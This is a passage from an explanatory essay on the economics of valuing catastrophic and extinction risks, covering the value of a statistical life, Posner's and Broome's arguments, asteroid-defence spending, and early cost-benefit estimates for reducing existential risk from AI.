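Even without any diversion, a world total depends heavily on the prices used. The IMF's figure of $126 trillion for 2026 uses market exchange rates. Adjusting for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries brings the total for the same goods and services to $223 trillion. Measures of household wealth also depend on exchange rates. UBS reports that wealth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by nearly 18% in 2025, partly because the euro rose almost 9% against the dollar, which raised the dollar value of existing houses without adding any new ones.

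Households also could not spend the $563 trillion of household wealth. That figure values homes and shares at roughly what they fetch when a few owners sell to willing buyers. If everybody tried to sell a third of their property at once to pay for protection, there would be no buyers, and prices would collapse. The houses would still exist, but nobody could convert them into means of protection such as vaccine factories.

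Paying for protection means moving people and materials from other work. The first laboratories could hire scientists who were already looking for jobs. Later ones would have to bid scientists away from hospitals and retrain people from other trades, so each unit of protection would cost more than the last. The goods that people still wanted would also become scarcer and more expensive. An estimate based on today's prices would leave out both changes.

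Hoehn and Randall count price changes as part of the policy and ask how much people could give up at the new prices and be no worse off than before. They also consider a unit of payment that people can do without. Giving up all of it may not offset the benefit of a very large policy, in which case the unit can't be used to measure that benefit. They therefore measure the payment as a share of all the resources people need, rather than as an amount of one thing.

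Martin and Pindyck likewise state their results as shares of consumption, which is safer than using dollars because a share can't exceed 100%. But the effect of giving up a share also depends on which goods it includes. The world could probably give up 20% of its output, mostly by cutting back on holidays, new cars and larger houses. If it gave up 60%, whether people could live on the remaining 40% would depend on how much of it was food, fuel and medicine. Prices from before the sacrifice would be a poor guide to what those goods were then worth.

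## When one event would kill everyone

Separate risks and a shared risk can give each person the same chance of dying. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people has a one-in-a-million risk of death this year. If the risks are separate, as with falls at home, about 8,000 people will die, almost certainly between 7,600 and 8,400. If the risk is shared, as with a giant asteroid, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone will die, and otherwise nobody will. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases.

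People who care only about their own survival would pay the same $10 each, or $80 billion in all, to remove either danger. Wolff points out in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* that different patterns of death can look identical to someone considering only their own situation. But Wolff doubts that regulators should treat a nuclear accident that would kill 100,000 people once every 100,000 years the same way as a hazard that kills one person a year.

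The VSL rule treats two risks alike if they have the same expected number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call it "catastrophe neutral" because it ignores whether the deaths would come together. The alternative is catastrophe aversion, a preference for whichever of two such risks has the less spread-out range of possible death tolls. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for some aversion. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths, and argues that losing two-thirds of Americans would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

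Richard Posner, an American judge, tried to include the extra loss by raising the VSL to reflect the horror of extinction. He valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, assuming 12 billion people at $28 million each. Nobody has measured that horror in dollars, and raising the VSL puts the total even further beyond what people could pay.

Giving catastrophes extra weight also conflicts with the idea that equal outcomes are fairer. Suppose two people face one of two coin tosses. In the first, either both live or both die. In the second, exactly one dies, and the coin decides which. Somebody averse to catastrophes prefers the second toss, but somebody who dislikes unequal outcomes prefers the first, because the two people share the same fate. By that standard extinction is perfectly fair, because everyone dies, which is a good reason not to rely on the standard for dangers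 of this size.

### When families die together

In his 1968 paper, Schelling imagined a family of four who have to fly and know that one of four planes is defective, but not which one. Each of them has a one-in-four chance of dying, however they split up. If they take separate planes, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn, whereas if they fly together, they will probably all survive, and if they don't, nobody will be left to grieve. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together. But the American President and Vice President fly separately so that one of them survives to govern. Both considerations apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to grieve or carry on.

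Whether parents would pay more or less to remove a risk because it is shared depends on their motive. Parents who want to avoid grief would pay less, since they would not outlive their children. Parents who pay for their children's sake would pay the same, because each child's risk is one in a million either way. Parents who take comfort in their family living on would pay more, because a shared death would take away that comfort too.

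That comfort counts as bequest utility, which lowers the VSL. Take someone with $2 million, a θ of 2 and, this time, a family. Their VSL for an ordinary risk is $10 million, so the gap between living and dying is 5 units of utility, each worth $2 million. Suppose dying and leaving the money to their family is 1 unit better than dying along with them. For a shared risk the gap is then 6 units, and the VSL is $12 million. But they would pay $1.71 million to avoid certain death for themselves and their family, only slightly more than the $1.67 million they would pay to avoid certain death alone, because after paying that they would have little left to add.

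A large shared risk also makes money less useful to everyone at once. Pratt and Zeckhauser's case for disregarding the dead-anyway effect depends on taxpayers living to use their money. If everyone has the same 50% chance of dying in one event, taxpayers are as likely as anyone else to lose the use of theirs. Spending on protection then does cost society less, so there is no longer a reason to cut the VSL from $20 million back to $10 million.

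Nobody could pay compensation after an extinction. When people die separately, their surviving relatives can claim on insurance or go to court. Any payment for a risk to everyone has to come beforehand, and people can enjoy it only until the event happens. The usual test of whether a project's gainers could compensate its losers still works while people face only a risk, but not after the event, when no gainers or losers would be left.

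### Paying for other people's safety

Part of the $12 million may overlap with what other people would pay. The parent would pay for the children's survival, and so would the children, if they are old enough to have money. Whether an analyst should count both payments depends on what the parent cares about.

Suppose a safety programme costs each of two neighbours $110 and gives each of them protection worth $100. Each cares enough about the other to feel a dollar's gain or loss to them as 30 cents of their own. If an analyst adds what each would pay for the other's safety but leaves out their concern for each other's money, the benefit is $130 each and the programme passes. Yet it makes both neighbours worse off, because each loses $10 and feels another $3 of loss on the other's behalf.

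The economist Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1982 that if people care about others' overall welfare in this way, the right VSL is the same as if they were selfish. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, found that analysts should count payments for others' safety in full only if the payers' concern for others is limited to safety. If each neighbour cared about the other's safety but not about what it cost the other, each would gain $20 from the programme, and the right figure would be $130. Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to more kinds and degrees of concern. Long (2013), in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, explains that concern for others can also make the ordinary VSL too high. This happens when people care mainly about one another's wealth,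 which safety measures use up.

When everyone is at risk, even a faint concern for strangers can greatly raise the total people would pay to reduce the risk. Suppose each person would pay one cent to prevent each stranger's death. A one-in-a-million risk to everybody amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so each person would pay $80 for strangers on top of the $10 they would pay for their own safety. The world total rises from $80 billion to $720 billion if people care only about strangers' safety, but stays at $80 billion if they care about strangers' overall welfare.

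That uncertainty is the same for separate and shared risks, because both threaten 8,000 lives on average. Rheinberger and Treich note that altruism of the kind Bergstrom and Jones-Lee studied depends on each person's chance of dying, as judged before the event, so it doesn't differ between a catastrophe and scattered deaths. Double counting is also less of a worry for young children, because they have no money of their own and a parent's payment is often the only evidence of what their safety is worth to anyone.

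### People who are not alive yet

Nobody can ask future people what they would pay to reduce the risk of extinction. Eight thousand scattered deaths would leave most of humanity's future intact, but extinction would eliminate it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's potential is at least 10,000 trillion lives, over a million for every person now alive. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if those people never exist. Adding up what living people would pay counts future people only as far as living people care about them, and some economists deliberately leave them out. Jones, for example, finds a case for heavy spending on AI risk without placing any value on future generations.

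For people who do care about their descendants, extinction risk and individual risk have different effects. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give each person a yearly risk of death, m, and humanity a yearly risk of extinction, M. Both risks make people impatient, since a benefit in fifty years is worth less to somebody who may not live to enjoy it. A selfish person gives next year's wellbeing (1 − M)(1 − m) times the weight of this year's, so the two risks count equally. Somebody who values every member of their family line equally multiplies that by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, the weight becomes 1 − M, and m drops out because children take the place of those who die, which cannot happen after extinction.

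Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version, in which births only partly make up for deaths because a child carries about half of a parent's genes. The table uses their formulas to compare the weight of wellbeing fifty years from now with that of wellbeing today, from each point of view. For the genetic lineage, it sets the exponent they use for lost genes at one half.

| Yearly risk of individual death | Yearly risk of extinction | Selfish person | Family line of constant size | Genetic lineage |
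|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 61% | 100% | 78% |
| 2% | None | 36% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 1% | 37% | 61% | 47% |

Paradoxically, people who recognise a risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and become more patient again.

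That exception matters more than it seems, because the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk. For a family line of constant size with the same wellbeing every year and a yearly risk of M, the formula makes the future worth 1/M years of wellbeing. Cutting the yearly risk from 10% to 9.9% raises this from 10 years to 10.1, while cutting it from 1% to 0.9% raises it from 100 years to 111. So a small cut is worth much less when the remaining risk is high. But cutting the risk from 10% to 1% adds 90 years. And if the high risk lasts for only one year before falling to 1%, each percentage point removed from it adds one year, however high it was. The paradox therefore applies mainly to small cuts in a lasting risk.

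The risk of extinction is too small to explain much of today's impatience. A 5% chance of extinction this century is about 0.05% a year. Growiec and Prettner cite discount rates averaging 33% a year in experiments and around 5% in models of whole economies, and adding 0.05 percentage points would barely change either. They also say that governments act as though the risk were zero, in which case it can't be what makes governments impatient.

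### What Americans pay to stop asteroids

Governments do spend money on guarding against an asteroid strike, which could kill everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones's model of spending on AI risk, Chevalier (2025) calculates what American spending on asteroid defence implies about the value of a life. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when NASA received funding for a test called DART. In 2022, DART changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was big enough to destroy a city.

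Each year, an asteroid that might end civilisation has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of striking the earth, and a smaller "city-killer" has about a 1 in 20,000 chance. The city-killer would have a 2% chance of landing in the United States, based on the country's share of the earth's surface. The combined risk to Americans is about 2.4 in a million a year. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved this, which removes a risk of 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 deaths prevented on average. The programme cost $3 billion on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million per life. At Jones's suggested benchmark of $7.5 million per life, it would have been worth spending about $31 billion.

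The implied value could be higher. Chevalier mentions continuing surveillance costs and the possibility that DART worked better than its planners expected. The calculation also multiplies the combined risk by the whole population, as though one city-killer would kill every American. If a city-killer killed 1% of Americans and the larger kind of asteroid killed half, the implied value would be about $2.4 million, still only a third of the benchmark. The implied value could also be lower, because the calculation counts only ten years of a permanent improvement and no foreign lives.

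A low cost per life may also just mean that NASA found a bargain. If the first $3 billion saved lives at $0.75 million each and the next project would have cost $10 million per life, a government with a VSL of $7.5 million would be right to stop. Chevalier assumes that more spending would have bought safety at the same rate, which avoids this problem, but acknowledges that the assumption may be wrong.

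Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, that they may care about it but misjudge very small risks, or that countries may leave others to pay. The first explanation fits the evidence poorly. Asteroids that could destroy a city but not cause extinction account for about 40% of the risk in the calculation. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all.

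Free-riding explains why most countries spend almost nothing, but not why the United States spends so little. The calculation counts only American lives, so American spending looks low even on selfish grounds. Americans can't rely on Europe either, since it spends about half as much per person. That leaves misjudgement as the most likely of the three explanations, though Congress may never have compared NASA's budget with a VSL. In 2005 it ordered NASA to find 90% of the larger near-Earth objects by 2020, but at first it provided little money for the search. Chevalier expects misjudgement and free-riding to be worse problems for AI, because the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion and countries that hold back on AI give up economic gains.

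### Whether people think extinction is worse than its deaths

People don't generally want a death to count for more because it happens in a large accident, although some regulators count it that way. Most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review found that people want it to count for less. When Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20% thought the single accident was worse. Nuclear accidents were an exception in one study, perhaps because people dread them and have no control over them.

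These results are a poor guide to extinction, since most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that people judge the badness of losing d lives as d raised to the power 0.84. By that formula, the shared danger at the start of this section would be only about a ninth as bad as the separate ones. Few people would accept that conclusion if they saw it spelled out.

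Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, compared separate and shared risks directly, but with money. They gave 91 people in Rome, mostly students, €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it. Participants would pay €2.21 on average to remove the risk when each person had a separate draw, and €1.92 when one draw decided for everybody, a statistically significant difference of 13%. People may mind a loss less when others suffer it too, but a shared loss of €20 doesn't wipe out whole families, as an event that killed everyone would. Participants would also pay more to insure against a fatal illness than against nuclear war, but that is much weaker evidence because they may have thought illness more likely.

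The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a test about extinction. Schubert and colleagues adapted it, asking people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Among respondents who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

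The others may still have thought extinction worse than its deaths alone. The first difference is 6.4 billion deaths, and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus whatever else people think extinction destroys. To choose the second, a person would have to consider the loss of humanity's future worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who considered it as bad as four billion deaths would choose the first, even though they thought extinction 50% worse than the deaths alone.

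The answers also depended heavily on how the question was presented. When Schubert and colleagues reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, the share choosing the second difference rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. When they described a very long and happy future for any survivors, it rose to 77% and 67%. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the share was 86% even without a prompt. Many people seem not to consider the long-term future until somebody mentions it, so a survey of willingness to pay could give very different totals depending on whether its introduction does so.

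More recent surveys suggest that people want action on extinction but don't consider it the top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of Americans thought extinction within a century would be bad, while around a quarter thought it neither good nor bad. The median American put the chance at 5% but said it would have to be 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. The corresponding medians in China were 15% and 40%.

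People's thresholds for making a risk the top priority barely reflect the number of lives at stake. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some respondents how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority, before asking the same about extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how people ranked extinction against healthcare or education. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change the ranking either.

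The median American in these surveys thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk. The model's θ = 2 formula gives a similar figure, 11% to 17% of resources for removing a 5% risk, if the VSL is 2.5 to 4 times forty years' output per head. The agreement is probably luck, because the question didn't say how much risk the money would remove, and respondents guessed that the world already spends 2%. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group to rank eight causes, extinction came sixth, behind law and order but ahead of car crashes, the subject of many surveys that economists use to estimate the VSL.

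## Whether a life's value should depend on the size of the risk

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He valued each life at $50,000, multiplied that by the six billion people then alive, and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future generations.

According to *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone's (2005) review of the book, Posner knew that the usual estimates averaged $7 million. He thought they were too high for this purpose, partly because they came from rich countries and partly because the chance of extinction was smaller than any risk in the studies. He used $2 million for an asteroid strike with a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000, so most of the reduction to $50,000 reflects the size of the risk.

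Posner reasoned from large risks to small ones. Someone who wants $7,000 to bear a 1 in 1,000 risk of death would want far more than 167 times as much to play Russian roulette, which is 167 times as risky. He expected the amount people want per unit of risk to keep falling as the risk shrinks, until it is almost nothing for minute risks.

Posner applied the figure to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine on Long Island that smashed gold nuclei together. A few people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched and shrink the Earth to a ball about 100 metres across. Most physicists thought this almost impossible. Posner assumed a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the machine's ten-year life after discounting. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion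 and its other costs at $1.7 billion. Counting the risk therefore turned a net gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law review article about attempts to stop such machines in court, shows how easily the answer changes. Posner admitted that he had made up the yearly benefit of $250 million, so Johnson replaced it with another arbitrary figure. The table gives both results, followed by two more calculations that use Johnson's ordinary VSL of $5 million and count only people alive today.

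| Value of a life | Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of disaster | Net value over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, doubled | $250 million | 1 in 10 million | −$100 million |
| $35,000, doubled | $350 million | 1 in 10 million | +$1.1 billion |
| $5 million | $250 million | 1 in 10 million | about −$25 billion |
| $5 million | $250 million | 1 in 500 million | −$100 million |

The last row matches the first because the ordinary VSL makes extinction 50 times as costly, at $30 quadrillion, but the chance of extinction is 50 times smaller. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, calculated that smaller chance as an upper limit, according to Parson (2007) in *The Big One*. So even a fiftyfold error in the cost of extinction may matter no more than which of two teams' probability estimates is used.

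### Why the discount fails

The standard model does not support Posner's discount, because in that model the VSL is most accurate for the smallest risks. The person from the earlier examples, with $2 million and a θ of 2, would pay $1 to remove a risk of 1 in 10 million, and the VSL rule overstates that by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. At $50,000 a life, removing the same risk would be worth half a cent.

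Posner's own formula does not produce such a discount either. Stone reports that Posner made the value of avoiding a risk r proportional to r/(1 − r)^10. Per unit of risk, that value is about 1,000 times as high for a 1 in 2 risk as for a minute one, and about six times as high for Russian roulette. But as the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the value per unit of risk falls by only 1%, far less than the 99% needed to cut the VSL from $5 million to $50,000.

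Parson describes the discount as a hundredfold cut in the value of a life for any chance of death below one in a million. With this cut-off, the answer depends on how the analyst divides up time. The collider's yearly risk of 1 in 10 million is low enough to be discounted, but its ten-year risk of one in a million is not. One person's share of the ten-year risk is worth $5 at $5 million a life, but only five cents if each year is priced separately at $50,000 a life and the amounts are added up.

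Posner had three arguments for the discount, and Parson finds none of them persuasive. The lack of studies of such small risks is not evidence of a lower value, because the sums involved would be a few dollars at most and hard to observe. People tend to ignore small risks, but they exaggerate those that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and the risk of extinction is probably all three. The models in which payments rise steeply at large risks also have the value per life levelling off to a constant once the risk is below about 1 in 1,000.

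A better explanation of why people ignore minute risks is that thinking about them takes effort. The physicist Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that most people are not troubled by a risk of 2 in 100 million, roughly an American's yearly chance of being killed by a shark. At $7 million a life, removing that risk is worth 14 cents to each person, which is hardly enough to justify a minute's thought. But a government acting for six billion people has to think about the risk only once, and removing it for all of them is worth $840 million.

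The discount also makes some smaller disasters cost more than extinction. In a talk on 2 March 2005, Posner priced a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* (the date is from Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 2005). That total included $700 trillion for the deaths, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Parson found the same total in the book. Posner thus priced the deaths of a third of Americans higher than the deaths of everyone. He priced an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his price for extinction.

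Posner meant the $600 trillion as a very conservative figure. Parson points out that he used it only for the two least likely disasters, and that a higher value would strengthen his case for more protection. But the discount can change whether spending looks adequate. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids, and the yearly chance of a strike big enough to cause extinction is about 1 in 100 million. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, the expected loss is $6 million a year, so the spending looks about right. At $2 million a life, with the same doubling, the expected loss is $240 million a year.

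Posner also used his totals to work backwards from spending to probability, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the $2 billion a year that the government spent on biological defence by a loss of $1 quadrillion, and took the result, 2 in a million, as the yearly probability implied by the spending. Since he thought the true probability was much higher, he concluded that the government was spending too little. Parson objects that this leaves out what the money can achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, and if a cheap measure can remove it, the right amount may be far below the expected loss.

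Posner later returned to the subject in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He gives $7 million as the median estimate for an American worker, but warns that the studies may not hold for risks much smaller than the 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 that most of them cover. Another contributor to the same book did not apply this caution in a post on the economics site Econlib (2008). Using $10 million a life, he valued a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people at $70 billion, or $10 each, which is the amount the standard model gives.

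### Whether the chance of dying changes what a life is worth

Johnson rejects the discount on principle, arguing that a life's value can't depend on the chance of losing it, because "dead is dead". Suppose a peach has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a lethal strain of E. coli. It either carries the strain or it doesn't, and the odds only describe what the eater doesn't know. If the peach kills the eater, they lose as much as they would have at odds of one in three.

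This counts against Posner, but Johnson then treats any payment that isn't proportional to the risk as irrational. That charge is reasonable for minute risks but not for large ones. The person with $2 million would want more than 20 times as much to bear a 10% risk of death as a 1% risk. They value their life equally in both cases, but the amount of good each extra dollar does them changes.

Johnson doubts that any value per life would make the calculation work for extinction. At $129,000 per year of life, a population of six billion lasting until the sun destroys the Earth in five billion years would be worth $3.87 septillion. But the figure could also be zero, because American courts generally award nothing for the instant death of someone with no family, and extinction would leave no one to grieve. Johnson concludes that courts should set these calculations aside and ask how likely the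 scientists are to have made a mistake.

That seems too pessimistic about pricing the risk to people alive today. Avoiding a 1 in 10 million risk of death is worth 50 cents to somebody with a VSL of $5 million, however many other people share the risk. The enormous range comes from disagreement over people who don't yet exist, and from a legal rule about damages that was never meant to measure what the dead have lost.

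### Broome's case against measuring in money

Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, attributes the problem to the use of money. He starts from expected utility theory, in which a risk is bad only because of what might happen. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death is therefore 1/10,000 as bad as death, and exposing 10,000 similar people to that risk is as bad as exposing one person to certain death.

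The compensation people demand isn't proportional to the size of the risk, because money is worth less to someone who is likely to die. Broome objects that money, which economists have called a measuring rod, is therefore not a constant measure.

The person with $2 million shows how much it changes. On the scale used earlier, death costs them 5 units of utility.

| Risk | Expected loss of utility | Would pay to avoid it | Payment per unit of utility | Would demand to bear it | Demand per unit of utility |
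|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | $999.50 | $2.0 million | $1,000.60 | $2.0 million |
| 1% | 0.05 | $95,000 | $1.9 million | $106,000 | $2.1 million |
| 10% | 0.5 | $667,000 | $1.3 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| 50% | 2.5 | $1.43 million | $0.6 million | no sum is enough | no limit |

The loss of utility is exactly proportional to the risk, as Broome says it should be, but the dollar amount is not. Up to a 10% risk, the dollar amount per unit of risk changes mostly because people become richer or poorer as they receive or pay money. Broome instead stresses the chance of dying before the money is spent.

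Each payment is still correct for the person who makes it. Giving up $667,000 would lower this person's utility by 0.5 units, as much as a 10% risk of death would. But multiplying the VSL by the world's population wrongly treats all these dollars as worth the same utility. It converts every unit of utility at $2 million, a rate that holds only for the first small slice of risk. The dollar value of eight billion deaths therefore need not be eight billion times that of one death, even if they are eight billion times as bad.

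Broome's objection to adding up payments applies well beyond risks to life. In 1941, the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the usual test, which then ranks each situation above the other. Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that even if we also require the reversal to fail, the test can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Robin Boadway pointed out in 1974 that a positive total doesn't guarantee that the gainers could compensate the losers, because paying the compensation would change prices.

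Broome would keep the payments as evidence but correct them for what money is worth to each person. Without that correction, safety in poor countries gets a lower priority because people there pay less for it, but they pay less because they need the money more, not because their lives are worth less. The same correction applies to people close to death, because the dead-anyway effect inflates their payments.

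Broome also separates fairness from badness. In 1982, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board concluded that deaths from radiation leaks would be better spread across the country than concentrated among a nuclear plant's neighbours, because the compensation people demand rises faster than the risk. Broome agrees that spreading the risk is fairer, but he thinks the Board's reasoning favours the fairer option only by coincidence, since the way compensation rises with risk has nothing to do with fairness.

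### Judging a project before anyone knows who will die

Broome first made his case in a 1978 paper, "Trying to value a life", which focused on the role of ignorance. Suppose that building a dam will certainly kill one of its 10,000 workers, and that nobody knows which. Each faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 and would accept about $1,000 to bear it, so $10 million buys everyone's agreement. If somebody then opens an envelope containing the victim's name, the named worker will refuse any sum, and payment can no longer justify the dam. The dam causes one death either way, and Broome didn't think that not knowing the victim's name could make that death acceptable.

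Jones-Lee, Alan Williams, and James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied in 1979, and David Ulph took up the dispute in 1982. The main defence of the standard method is that people have to decide with the information they have at the time. With that information, all 10,000 workers would take the job, and hardly any road or building would be approved if its victims could veto it with hindsight.

This answer works well when nobody can find out who is in danger and everybody shares the risk, but less well when the government could find out. If the minister has a sealed envelope naming the people in danger, leaving it unopened lowers the measured cost of the dam without making anyone safer.

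Linnerooth points out that the defence also implies that an analyst who follows people's payments will not save as many lives as the budget allows. People with a 50% chance of survival and no heirs have a VSL of $20 million, compared with $10 million for the same people in good health. A government using those figures would spend $15 million to prevent one death in the first group but refuse to spend $12 million to prevent one in the second. Moving money from the first group to the second would save more people. Pratt and Zeckhauser's adjustment removes this anomaly and is close to the correction Broome wants.

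The puzzle about names doesn't arise for a danger that would kill everyone, because either everyone will die or no one will. The rest of the dispute hardly matters when the risk of extinction is minute, since payments are then almost exactly proportional to how bad the risk is, but the two sides still disagree about a risk of 10%.

### Counting deaths, years or wellbeing instead

The simplest way to assess the risk without using money is to count expected deaths, as Kent did for the collider. One team of physicists had calculated that the chance that it would destroy the Earth over ten years was at most 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". With six billion people on Earth, that limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Another team's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000. Kent argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120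 people, and that anyone averse to risk should find a gamble with the same expected deaths at least as bad. The leader of a CERN safety panel said it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

The multiplication is reasonable because each person's risk is tiny. At $5 million each, 120 deaths come to $600 million, which is more than the $400 million gain that Posner expected from the collider. But the physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. As Kent acknowledges, the true risk could be zero, and current theory implies that it is. The figure of 120 deaths is therefore a reason to look for a tighter limit, but only a weak reason to think the collider is dangerous.

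Kent also needs a way to decide how many expected deaths are too many. He borrows one from British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect reject any yearly chance above one in a million of killing about five people. Applied to the whole world, the same standard limits the yearly chance of extinction to about 1 in 10^15. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years makes the limit ten million times stricter. These limits don't account for an experiment's benefits, and Kent accepts that this criticism is partly fair.

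Counting deaths treats losing a few weeks of life the same as losing fifty years. Broome would count years of life instead, adjusted for how good they are. To find the adjustment, he would ask what people would pay for a little more life of various kinds, then rescale the answers so that an equally good year counts equally for everyone. A rough version gives every year of healthy life the same value in every country and sets exchange rates between currencies to match. He warns that his method leaves out any value the human species has apart from its members' wellbeing, so it may miss part of what makes extinction bad.

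Economists can also rank policies with a social welfare function, which combines everyone's wellbeing into one number. The simplest adds it up, while others give extra weight to people who are badly off. In a 2014 paper, Matthew Adler, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich compared several such functions with the VSL and showed that they need not rank safety measures in the same order. In *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh adds up wellbeing over time, multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 for ever after extinction. Wellbeing can therefore recover after a recession but not after extinction.

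Suppose the world can remove a 10% risk of extinction if everybody gives up 35% of their lifetime income. Suppose also that all eight billion people have the same resources and preferences as the person with $2 million, that each has 40 years left to live, and that the lost income doesn't shorten anyone's life.

| What the analyst counts | Loss from the risk | Loss from paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
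| Dollars, by the VSL rule | $1 million each | $700,000 each | Pay |
| Dollars, by willingness to pay | $667,000 each | $700,000 each | Bear the risk |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | None | Pay |
| Expected years of life | 4 years each | None | Pay |
| Years adjusted for wellbeing | 4 years each | 4.3 years each | Bear the risk |
| Total wellbeing of people alive now | 0.5 units each | 0.54 units each | Bear the risk |
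| Total wellbeing, with one future generation | 1 unit for each person alive | 0.54 units for each person alive | Pay |

Judging by willingness to pay gives the same answer here as judging by the total wellbeing of people alive now, because everyone has the same income and preferences. Both methods depend on how much wellbeing people lose as they get poorer. If θ were 1, people would pay up to 39% of their income, and paying would be worthwhile by both methods.

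An analyst who counts only deaths or unadjusted life-years would favour paying even if it cost 99% of everybody's income, as long as the resulting poverty killed fewer than 800 million people. To avoid that result, the analyst has to decide how much income is worth giving up to prevent a death, which amounts to setting a price on preventing it.

Adding one future generation of the same size and income as today's doubles the loss from extinction, much as Posner's doubling did. Whether that generation should count is a moral question. Leigh contrasts the view that extra happy lives make the world better with the view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody who exists. An analyst who counts future people must also choose a discount rate. Leigh calculates that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now. If the future generation in the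 example lived 60 years from now, discounting at 5% would cut its weight to about a twentieth, and the choice would again be to bear the risk.

Giving extra weight to the badly off can also change the answer, depending on when the analyst applies it. Suppose the formula adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing over their remaining years. If the analyst takes the square root of each person's expected wellbeing, the formula still favors bearing the risk, because everyone's expected wellbeing is slightly higher if they bear it than if they pay. It favors paying if the analyst instead takes the square root of the wellbeing each person actually ends up with, because those who die have none.

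## Cost-benefit estimates for AI extinction risk

Several economists and philosophers have calculated how much to spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone, and most conclude that governments spend far too little. Some apply the VSL rule to risks of about 1% or less, where it is fairly accurate if people can pay out of lifetime resources. Others use a utility function, in which payments level off by themselves. Their answers still differ enormously, mainly because they assume different things about how much spending would reduce the risk and how good life would be if AI went well.

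### Jones's $100,000 and the Covid-19 comparison

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the VSL rule, under which removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones spreads the payment over the ten or twenty years before the danger might arrive, at 5% to 10% of income a year.

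Multiplication causes little error here. With θ at 2, the person with $2 million from the earlier examples would pay $95,000, close to the $100,000 that multiplication gives. If the whole payment had to come from one year's GDP per person, they would pay only about $46,000, less than half as much as the rule gives. So $100,000 is a reasonable figure as long as the country has a decade or more to pay.

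Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stayed at home, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones argues that if 4% of GDP was a sensible response to the smaller risk, a similar sum could be worthwhile for the larger one.

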